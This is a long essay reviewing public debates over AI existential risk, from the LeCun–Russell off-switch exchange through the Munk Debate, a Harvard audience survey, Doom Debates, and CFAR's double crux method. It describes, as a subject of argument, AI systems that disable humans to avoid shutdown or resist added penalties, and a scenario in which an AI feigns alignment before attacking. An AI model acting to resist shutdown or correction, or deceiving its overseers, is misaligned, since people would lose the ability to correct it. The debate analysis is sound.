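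In the toy problem, LeCun's safeguard can be a penalty of c for disabling a human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − c, so the robot leaves the human alone as long as c is larger than p. LeCun was right that designers can fix this case, though Russell was also right that the robot presses the button without the fix. The remaining question was whether designers would foresee all the harmful actions open to a very capable system. LeCun's plan was to add safeguards later for any they missed, which works if the system doesn't prevent the change. By Russell's reasoning it might, since a new penalty would interfere with its current objective just as the off switch would.

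In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout thought that few people had significantly changed their minds and that the debate could disorient a newcomer. He thought the participants should have debated how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, given a realistic environment and their beliefs about what objectives an AI might have. This is a fair criticism of both sides. Russell proved that power-seeking can be optimal in one small world, and LeCun described safeguards that might prevent it, but neither gave an estimate that the other could dispute.

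A commenter on *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* attributed LeCun and Russell's disagreement to their working habits. LeCun is an experimentalist who expects engineers to solve problems as they appear. To persuade him, Russell would have to show that this particular problem needs a theory in advance, and that he was not just recommending the way he likes to work. That seems right, and Russell's coffee robot example does not show this. People eventually stopped posting, without formally ending the thread.

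### Yudkowsky against two colleagues

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky held a series of long text conversations with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who had recently founded the Alignment Research Center. Both men took the risk from AI seriously enough to work on it full time, so neither was a skeptic, but they disputed Yudkowsky's confidence and his reasons for thinking that catastrophe was nearly certain.

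The participants typed to each other in a private chat room, and Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, published the transcripts from that November. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, moderated Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo. He was hardly neutral, but he could stop the two when they lost track of the argument. The participants could write careful paragraphs and quote them later, but they still answered within minutes and often pursued several arguments at once. Ngo and Soares both wrote summaries afterwards, so readers can see how differently they understood the same conversation.

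Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky argued that somebody would need an AI strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Such an AI has to search for actions that work in the real world despite obstacles, and he thought this search was the dangerous part. He thought having the AI write a plan instead of acting would hardly help, because people who follow a plan they don't understand are still carrying out whatever the search found.

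Ngo mainly replied by distinguishing solving hard problems from pursuing goals. A system might become very good at science, or at alignment research, because people trained it to answer questions, and it might do much of the useful work before it started to pursue large goals of its own. He also asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory of goal-directed minds had made in advance. Yudkowsky compared his position to that of a physicist who knows, without finding the faulty part, that a design for a perpetual motion machine will fail. The comparison helps only someone who already trusts the theory. People accept the physicist's verdict because thermodynamics has passed many tests, and Ngo was asking for evidence that Yudkowsky's theory had passed similar ones.

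The exchange with Christiano was about the speed of progress, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had left unsettled thirteen years before. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" had defined "slow" progress in a way that anyone can check, as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even the slow version would be the fastest growth in history.

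Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that does a job extremely well, someone will build one that does it slightly worse, and companies will already be making money from that. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and habit could keep AI out of most of the economy until a system appeared that no longer needed permission, so people might see no warning in growth figures. He again cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for the ability to invent technology. AI companies do select for useful abilities, so they are likely to make the gains one at a time, leaving fewer to arrive in a single jump. This is a better answer than Hanson's to the same example because it explains why the example might not apply to AI.

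Yudkowsky and Christiano then spent a long time looking for a near-term event to which they gave different odds. This was surprisingly difficult because, although they disagreed deeply about how the world might end, they expected much the same from the next few years. They finally found such an event in the mathematics olympiad and bet on it. Neither man's views on the main question noticeably softened. Still, they agreed on what would count as slow and found one event to disagree about, which is more than the 2008 exchange had achieved. It helped that both accepted the danger and didn't need to argue about whether the subject was respectable.

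### Alexander and Pinker

The 2026 exchange between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker began as a quarrel. On September 20, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate, with an audience vote and money on the result. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has expressed doubts about such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

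In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined six days later. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they turn a complex issue into a choice between two sides, reward quick insults, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He liked the idea of a bet, but thought people should bet on verifiable predictions. He denied attacking anyone personally, stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and set out four arguments for Alexander to answer.

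Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on October 6. He agreed that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but said that had not been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and had wanted to read it back to him on a stage. In the letter, however, he quoted Pinker's arguments and answered them in order before turning to Pinker's conduct. This gave the exchange something like an agenda, although the two had never agreed on a single question to debate and had no moderator.

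Pinker replied nearly seven weeks later, on November 23, with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which is about fifty pages long. According to its subtitle, it covers intelligence, consciousness, altruism, rationality, and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

Pinker and Alexander disagreed most directly about the nature of intelligence. Pinker objected to treating it as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for placing the limit just below human level. He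 added that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists find a general factor of ability in people, and there is similar evidence in rats, primates and birds. AI models that translate better usually also write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

Alexander also cited Pinker's past statements about AI against him. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* recounts that in 2022 Pinker was one of several people more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. GPT-3 and its predecessor could not reliably add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander had predicted larger models would stop making such errors, while Pinker had guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would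 improve exponentially. GPT-4 got the trophy problem right, and Alexander pointed out that an internal OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

These failed predictions are good evidence that Pinker underestimated how fast AI would improve. They do not show that his account of intelligence is wrong, since a collection of separate abilities can improve all at once. But if AI overtakes people at planning, persuasion and engineering, it hardly matters to Alexander's argument whether one calls its intelligence a quantity or a toolbox. Pinker's remark about observation is a stronger objection. A system could outthink every human scientist and still have to wait months for an experiment. That limits how fast it could gain power, but would not stop it from eventually doing so.

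A second argument concerned what AI needs from people. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, reports that Pinker considers AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity to be insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander believes that people will hand the power over. Each man understood the other on this point. Pinker's argument works well against a machine that attacks while people still run the power stations. In *AI 2027*, however, the AI waits until its alignment problem appears to have been solved, cures most diseases, and fills the prairies with factories and solar panels before it attacks. The scenario therefore already accounts for the AI's dependence on people and gives it time to end that dependence. To rebut this scenario, Pinker would have to show that people would refuse to hand over so much or would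 notice in time, so the dispute is about premise 5.

They also argued about probabilities. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and according to Robbins, Pinker dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points". In an earlier passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI start from a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones, cut off from biology, psychology and the history of technology. Nobody can check an estimate like Alexander's against a record of past extinctions. But calling a scenario preposterous also assigns it a very low probability, so the lack of evidence may undermine Pinker's confidence as well as Alexander's estimate.

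Pinker and Alexander seem to have talked past each other on motives. In 2022 Pinker had written of people who imagine that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* replied that Pinker did not seem to understand the other side's argument, because instrumental convergence involves no lust. The same mismatch appeared in the 2019 thread, where LeCun denied that machines would have a drive to dominate and Russell described a robot that did harm without one. By Robbins's account, Alexander's worry in 2026 is that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Yet when Pinker discussed the subject on a podcast four days after his essay, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, advertised the episode by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Answering no to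 that question does not address Alexander's worry.

With no limit on length, the exchange also strayed from the question of whether AI is dangerous. Robbins describes a dispute over whether AI systems can suffer, in which Pinker called concern about this "depraved" and Alexander compared doubters to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anesthesia. The question is serious, but a machine could be deadly or harmless whether or not it can suffer. Much of the rest was about whether Pinker had insulted people like Alexander, so readers who wanted to know about the danger had to find the relevant parts themselves.

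Robbins scored the exchange two and a half to one for Pinker, and complained that the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" without learning what they disagreed about. She thought both men agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Their agreement on a ban is doubtful, because in the same piece she reports Alexander as saying that if alignment research falls short, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

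The audience may have mattered more than the choice of writing over speech. Thousands of people read open letters addressed to one man, and neither writer could easily give ground. Pinker's private correspondence with Hanania went differently. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published their email discussion about AI and wrote that his conversations with Pinker and Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". But he already partly agreed with them, having just published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence.

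### When one author writes both parts

Some writers avoid these difficulties by writing both sides themselves. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote a dialogue in which someone who thinks there is no need to worry about dangerous superhuman AI asks the questions, and someone who is concerned answers them. He wanted to clarify the arguments, first of all for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

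Bengio's dialogue with an imagined doubter is much tidier than any of the real exchanges. Nobody insults anyone, each objection gets a direct reply, and a newcomer can find the usual objections in one place. The doubter also makes reasonable arguments. One question compares AI safety rules today with airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies that he used to think exactly like this. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, and he cut his estimate of the time left before superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. The doubter is therefore partly Bengio's former self, so he knows the position from having held it, but it is the position of someone whom the evidence did persuade.

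Before the dialogue Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities. A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic. C is that, given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defenses would protect humanity even so. The overall risk is then roughly

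P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. A reader who gives all four 50% gets about 19%. If she raises only D to 95%, she gets about 2%, so confidence in defenses is enough to make her a skeptic. Bengio suggests that readers may want to repeat the poll after the dialogue. A reader who does so can measure how much her beliefs changed, which none of the four real exchanges allowed.

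The doubter never responds to an answer before moving on to another question, so the reader doesn't find out whether a real doubter would have been satisfied. For example, the doubter claims that good AI can help defend people against rogue AI. Bengio answers that this probably requires safe and aligned AI, and that he would not trust it as the only protection. LeCun made a similar claim in 2019, arguing that a specialized machine beats a general one given equal computing power. The doubter doesn't mention that argument in this part of the dialogue, so Bengio doesn't have to answer it.

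In another question, the doubter says a superhuman AI could understand human needs and values, so people could simply tell it not to do harm. Bengio replies that understanding what people want is different from doing it, and that when societies have tried to state their wishes in laws, corporations have found loopholes. LeCun had offered laws as an example of how people successfully shape each other's behavior. He might well answer that society survives these loopholes because legislators keep closing them. Bengio would then have to explain why nobody could keep closing loopholes with AI, which is where the two men actually disagree.

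## Debates before an audience

Bengio also argued with skeptics of AI risk in June 2023, when he and three other researchers held an Oxford-style debate before a sold-out hall in Toronto. In this format, one side defends a motion, a sentence stated in advance, and the other side attacks it, with a moderator overseeing timed turns. The audience votes on the motion before the first speech and again after the last.

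The side that gains more votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), an analysis of the American series Intelligence Squared, gives the example of a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance". The side in favor won because it gained 20 percentage points, while the side against gained 5. Both could gain because the audience could also vote "undecided". According to *Winning on the Merits* (2017), which uses the same debates, each side opens with a seven-minute statement, then the moderator takes questions from the audience and the panelists, and nobody learns the results until the end.

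The rule stops a team from winning just because its position was already popular. But it also gives a committed supporter a reason to vote against her own side at the start.

### The Munk Debate

The motion in Toronto was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped lead that spring's call for a pause, spoke in favor. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against. Mitchell had argued much the same question with Stuart Russell on the organizers' podcast two years earlier, as CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

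The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters shortly beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the interviews. LeCun planned to tell the audience that AI safety is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He said that nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, and that nobody has yet invented the kind of system that will reach human-level AI. He also made his usual points about gradual progress and machines without a drive to dominate, and said people won't build human-level AI if they find they can't make it safe.

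Mitchell argued that today's AI systems have no desires, and that people imagine goals in them because the systems use human language. Her example of hype was a news story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. She said a human tester had in fact suggested using a worker and typed everything in. She also thought that society's institutions have enough layers to absorb a sudden shock, and that talk of extinction could itself do harm.

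Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, much as people drive species extinct by clearing forests for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of a very capable system. Or companies, armies and governments might hand over their decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do, until people are neither needed nor in control. Bengio mainly argued, as in his written dialogue, that once powerful AI is easy to obtain, somebody will almost certainly give it catastrophic instructions.

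The two skeptics defended different positions. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI is possible but denied that people would lose control of it. Mitchell thought it was too far off to take seriously. Audience members who voted against the motion might have agreed with either of them, but they could not indicate which on the ballot.

Griffiths also asked each speaker which opposing argument deserved the most credence. Mitchell chose misuse by bad actors, though she doubted that AI gives them a new way to destroy humanity. LeCun said that today's language models would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, though he did not believe it would. He had a safer design in mind, but nobody had built it, so he did not know whether it would work. This is more than a debater would want to concede on stage, and it shows a concerned opponent what to ask about. Tegmark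 and Bengio gave reasons for hope and named no opposing argument that troubled them.

The motion caused trouble because it specified no probability or date. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as telling the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could vote for the motion on Tegmark's reading and against it on LeCun's, and could change their vote during the evening without changing their estimate. Bengio told LeCun that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must believe there is a problem. LeCun could agree and still vote against the motion, because he expected engineers to solve the problem. He and Bengio differed over whether a danger that people will probably fix counts as a threat, which the motion left undefined.

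### Counting the votes

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system then broke down, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. The first figures were 61% for and 39% against, and the later tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

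A few days later Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. If 1,000 people voted, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and only 30 supporters then changed sides, the second vote would be 640 to 360, and 3% of the audience would have changed their minds. If instead each team won over a tenth of the other side's voters, the motion would lose 67 supporters and gain 33. That would leave 636, which also rounds to 64%, but 100 people would have changed their minds. At the extreme, 360 supporters and all 330 opponents could have switched sides and produced the same result.

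The second case also shows that the rule favors the less popular team. A team that starts with a third of the votes has twice as many people to win over as its opponents have, so it wins if both teams persuade equally well.

Because people voted by email, the result could also have arisen without anyone changing sides. If half of the opponents replied but only 44% of the supporters did, the count would again be about 64% to 36%. Von Wendt notes that the number of replies is unknown and that the difference may be random. The result is therefore weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell persuaded more people than Bengio and Tegmark did, and almost no evidence of how many people the debate affected.

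The debate did not bring the speakers closer together. Von Wendt's summary had listed "10%-50%" as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe, and Bengio corrected it in the comments. The figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands. If a careful viewer on Bengio's side could confuse the two probabilities, others in the hall probably did too.

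Seven weeks after the debate, Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty and to avoid overconfident public statements. He did not mention Toronto, but a debate that ends with an audience vote encourages such statements. About a year later, after "numerous debates", many of them with LeCun, he explained in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* why the other side's arguments had not reassured him. He wrote that many of these arguments were intuitions of people who felt certain there was no danger. LeCun was still unworried in 2026.

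### An evening at Harvard

The simplest way to fix the counting problem is to match each person's second answer to their first. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, using a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand human goals. The audience then asked questions for about 13 more minutes.

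Attendees filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the debate. Its main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended. The first survey had 129 respondents and the second had 113, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

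The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though the median moves a whole 20-point range as soon as the middle person's answer crosses a boundary. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The Munk Debate's results would have shown only the equivalent of the net change, 23 people.

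How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event caused the gap between them.

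Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. This rests on two people. If each of them had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. That the experts moved less than the newcomers is better supported, and it is also what one would expect, since they had heard most of it before. (Whether experts change their minds over months of argument is a separate matter, which forecasting tournaments have tested.)

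The audience's initial estimate was unusually high. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median of 5%. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because Kestin and Soares asked for a conditional forecast, telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who says 70% on that assumption, but is 90% sure that governments will step in and remove the danger, has an overall estimate of about 7% and would not count as concerned in the usual sense. People who go to hear the co-author of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are also likely to take the idea seriously already. The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was 93% before Soares spoke and 96% afterwards, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll of voters.

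There was no control group, but this matters less than it did for Gates's interviews, where five months passed before the follow-up. Little besides the event could have changed people's minds in that hour. A control group could help show which part of the event was responsible. The arguments may have persuaded people, or an hour of thinking about extinction may make it feel more likely whatever the speaker says. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the guest. A second evening, with LeCun or Mitchell giving the 13-minute talk and Kestin collecting objections from the other side, would help distinguish these explanations.

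Kestin and Soares interpret the results as genuine changes in belief, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little beforehand. However, a fluent speaker with a bad argument might have the same effect. An hour with one advocate is not obviously a good reason for a newcomer to feel much surer about a question on which researchers disagree. Newcomers heard the objections from a moderator who was relaying them and had no position of his own to defend.

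Kestin and Soares were also the moderator and the speaker, so they were measuring the success of their own event. They acknowledge several limits, including the self-selected audience, the single speaker and social pressure. They published the exact questions and the results for each group, which makes their interpretation easier to check. They did not survey the audience again later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

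### Doom Debates

Most public arguments about AI risk now happen online, without a physical venue or a vote. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira started the show *Doom Debates* in mid-2024, and Rephonic listed 170 episodes in June 2026. His guests have included Roon, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Ben Goertzel, who wants AGI sooner. Episodes often last two hours, so guests have far more time than the six minutes allowed for an opening statement in Toronto.

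Shapira is openly an advocate. He puts the probability of doom at 50% by 2040. Shapira (2026) writes in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that the show's mission is to lower that probability through good public debate, and he would like people to stop dismissing the risk as below 1%. He is therefore both debater and host, and he also publishes the recording. This gives one side a lot of control, although guests know this in advance and viewers can watch the whole exchange.

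Some Doom Debates episodes are more structured than the show's name suggests. In the show's chapter list for an episode on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky's rhetoric encourages violence, the guest's opening position comes first, and the chapter on common ground lasts just over a minute. After the opening position, Shapira spends almost 15 minutes on an "ideological Turing test", in which a debater tries to state an opponent's view well enough that it could pass for the opponent's own.

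On June 6, 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira tried a format borrowed from the web series *Surrounded*, in which one person debates a ring of opponents. Nine people from the rationalist community, which has discussed AI risk for years, challenged his claim that doom is likely. Shapira (2026) opens the recording with part of his exchange with a man called Federico. Shapira restates Federico's argument that people like Shapira will warn that AGI is coming soon and is dangerous, that humanity will respond sanely, and that AGI therefore won't come soon. Federico says, "Exactly," and Shapira replies, "I claim humanity is generally insane."

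Shapira did well to put the argument in his own words and get his opponent to confirm them, so the two men knew what they were disagreeing about. Federico also made a good point. He denied premise 5, that people would fail to stop a dangerous AI, arguing that the warnings themselves change what people do. A forecast of doom could then turn out to be wrong because people listened to it. Shapira could have pointed out a weakness in this argument. If people find it reassuring, they may stop acting on the warnings, and then the argument no longer works.

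Shapira's answer is funny, but he was asked about evidence and instead judged the whole species. Both sides had given better examples in the interviews before the Munk Debate. Tegmark recalled that biologists had got biological weapons banned and had decided against cloning humans. LeCun noted that governments and engineers had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets because they were too dangerous. Bengio gave a counterexample, the decades of slow action on climate change. It would have been useful to ask which of these cases AI resembles, and why. Shapira's answer is also awkward for his own show, which is meant to lower the risk by informing people and so depends on their being at least somewhat sane.

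The opening clip ends on that line, before Federico can answer. That is a natural place to cut because it makes people want to watch the rest. But anyone who sees only the clip will remember the joke without learning whether Federico had a reply.

### Performance and reach

Pinker refused to debate Alexander live because he saw formal debates as a spectator sport, and there is evidence for his view. *Winning on the Merits* found that who wins is linked to the speakers' style as well as the content of their arguments. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* found that laughter and applause correlated with the final vote. The researchers took this as a sign that the votes are meaningful. The votes do reflect how the audience felt, but people can applaud a good line without thinking it is true.

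Von Wendt's advice after the Toronto debate shows that debaters learn tactics from such an evening. He is firmly on the concerned side and thought that LeCun and Mitchell had much weaker arguments. He suspected that Mitchell's complete dismissal of the risk had made LeCun look moderate, and he suggested that Bengio might do better next to someone like Yudkowsky, who would make him look moderate too. This might well win votes, but it would not give the audience any better reason to believe Bengio.

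However, *Winning on the Merits* found that strong content also helps debaters, so charm alone does not decide a debate. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men. He still moved towards Bengio's view, mostly because he already knew and agreed with what the skeptics said, while a few of Bengio's points were new to him.

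The main defense of debates is that they reach people who will never read a paper. In the notes to a podcast conversation, Shapira says *Doom Debates* has 30,000 watch hours. The Harvard event lasted about an hour and drew about 180 people, so matching that total would take more than 160 such events. Watch hours measure attention rather than belief change, and many viewers may already agree with Shapira. Still, a technical report seems unlikely to get that kind of audience.

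The Harvard results support both the charge and the defense. Newcomers changed their views most, so a debate that reaches them can make a difference, and people have to hear the arguments somewhere first. But newcomers are also least able to tell a good argument from a confident one. It is therefore important to have a speaker who really holds the opposing view, as in Toronto, and to ask each person for a probability, as at Harvard, but neither event did both.

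## How to find the claim that would change a mind

Kestin and Soares could measure how much each person in their Harvard audience changed their view, but they could not tell from their survey which claim had changed people's minds, or what would have changed the minds of the 54 who gave the same answer twice. To find out, someone has to ask people what their views depend on, and people often don't know until they try to answer.

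In 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops, published a method for finding the claim that would change a mind. Suppose a woman believes claim A. Another claim, B, is a crux for her if learning that B is false would be enough to make her give up A. If she is talking to a man who rejects both claims, B is a double crux when learning that B is true would also be enough to make him accept A.

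### Strong arguments, disputed topics and red flags

A claim can be true, important and well argued without being anyone's crux. Suppose a skeptic gives each of the first four premises of the argument for AI risk 80%, but gives premise 5, that people would fail to stop a dangerous system, only 5%. Her overall estimate is then 2%. If someone convinces her completely of premise 3, that AI may have unintended goals, her estimate rises to 2.6%. She could sincerely call the argument excellent and barely change her view, because only a change on premise 5 could move her estimate far.

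People also argue at length about topics that neither side's view depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data from a 2023 study of people who disagree about AI risk, includes an example. Eve, one of the skeptics, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. She also saw a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her extinction estimate would still be 3% if both happened, so an opponent who convinced her that such attacks were coming would not change it.

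Warning signs are harder to tell apart from cruxes. Suppose a skeptic at 1% says she would jump to 50% if an AI system deliberately killed thousands of people by 2030, but puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. By CFAR's definition, this is a crux for her. But it is not much use for making progress with her, because she will almost certainly learn only that it didn't happen, as she expected. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2024 report on the study Eve took part in, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call such events "red flags" and keep the word "crux" for questions whose answers a person expects to matter. Writing down a red flag is still worthwhile, because it commits the skeptic in advance to what would alarm her.

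### The double crux procedure

CFAR's method has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. Two people may hold opposite views, or one may be 60% sure of something and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific case, and where possible discuss what someone should do instead of what is true in general.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person writes down her own before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists.
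4. Check them. Both people imagine that the proposed crux is true, then that it is false, and notice whether their view would really change.
5. Repeat, until they reach something they could look up or test.

Suppose Maya puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century at 20%, and Tom puts it at 1%. They choose to discuss a concrete question instead of the two numbers. Maya thinks governments should make AI companies get approval from outside testers before releasing their most capable systems, and Tom doesn't.

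Maya and Tom each list their reasons. Maya supports an approval system because she thinks the companies' own tests will miss dangerous behavior and the public would trust AI more. Tom opposes it because he thinks those tests are good enough and the system would protect big companies from small rivals. Maya says that public trust alone would not justify the system, and Tom says he would accept some protection for big companies if the danger were real. That leaves the question of whether the companies' tests are good enough, which both say is their crux.

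Then they check it. Tom imagines a system that passes all of its maker's tests and, a week after release, copies itself onto other people's servers. He notices that he would still oppose the approval system, because outside testers would probably have missed the problem too. So this was not his crux, although he had sincerely said it was. They try another claim, that outside testers would catch dangerous behavior that the companies miss. Tom would support approval if that were true. Maya admits that if it were false, approval would only cause delay, and she would drop the proposal. This claim is a double crux, and they have a way to test it. Somebody could plant hidden faults in several AI models, let a company's team and an outside team search for them, and count what each team finds.

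Maya and Tom still disagree, but CFAR would count this as a success because they now agree on what the answer depends on. However, they have moved from discussing a forecast to discussing a policy. Maya is still at 20% and Tom at 1%, and the experiment might not change either number. CFAR's advice to discuss actions makes a dispute easier to handle, but settling the crux of a policy dispute often doesn't settle the disagreement about the underlying forecast.

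According to CFAR, double crux requires both people to be able to think that they might be the one who is wrong, assume that the other person has honest reasons, believe that the question has an answer, and be curious about it. They also have to show each other the weak points in their own views, so the method is poorly suited to conversations in front of an audience. When only one person knows the method and the other is already angry, a request to discuss underlying reasons may sound like a trap. CFAR mainly advises the person who knows the method to find out what the other person sees that she doesn't, and to draw out his beliefs without attacking them. It also advises her to show how her own beliefs might be proved wrong.

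CFAR offered only its own experience, not measurements, as evidence that double crux works. It admitted that there was "some form of magic in the search for cruxes" that it could not yet teach reliably. In *Double Crux*, the CFAR handbook's chapter on the method, Sabien gives its status as "Preliminary/tentative". Dan, who works at CFAR, advised people to keep typical cases in mind and not to apply the technique to disagreement in general. In typical cases, both people care about the answer, and examining each other's thinking is one of the better ways to find it.

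### Beliefs with many weak reasons

The main objection to double crux is that most beliefs don't depend on a single claim. A person who doubts that AI will destroy humanity may have a dozen modest reasons, such as the record of failed predictions, the difficulty of killing everyone and the slow spread of new technology. Refuting any one of them wouldn't change her mind. CFAR concedes that this happens, describing two people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

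This is more of a problem than CFAR's brief remark suggests. If any five of eight reasons are enough to support a person's view, she can lose three and keep it, but losing any four would change her mind. An opponent who tests the reasons one at a time, leaving the other seven in place, will find no crux and may wrongly conclude that nothing could move her.

Participants can ask how far a claim would move a probability instead of whether it would overturn a belief. Suppose someone would start at even odds on a catastrophe, but has eight independent reasons for doubt, each of which halves the odds. She ends up at 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. Losing one reason moves her to 0.8%, which looks negligible. Losing four moves her to 6%, and losing five moves her to 11%, where she would count as concerned. Each reason is a partial crux, and its size doesn't depend on whether losing it would make her count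 as concerned.

Real reasons overlap, so their effects do not combine this neatly. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people about one event at a time, not how they would react to several surprises together. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this in *Conditional Trees*. They gave forecasters sets of four events and asked for the probability of each combination of events happening or not, and of extinction given that combination. Four events already make 16 combinations, and a dozen would make 4,096, too many for anyone to assess by hand.

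### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure of a partial crux the value of information, or VOI. U stands for the main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C for the event that might be a crux. A participant gives three probabilities: that U happens, that C happens, and that U happens if C does (a conditional forecast). These determine the probability of U if C doesn't happen, because the participant's overall estimate of U must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely C is to happen or not.

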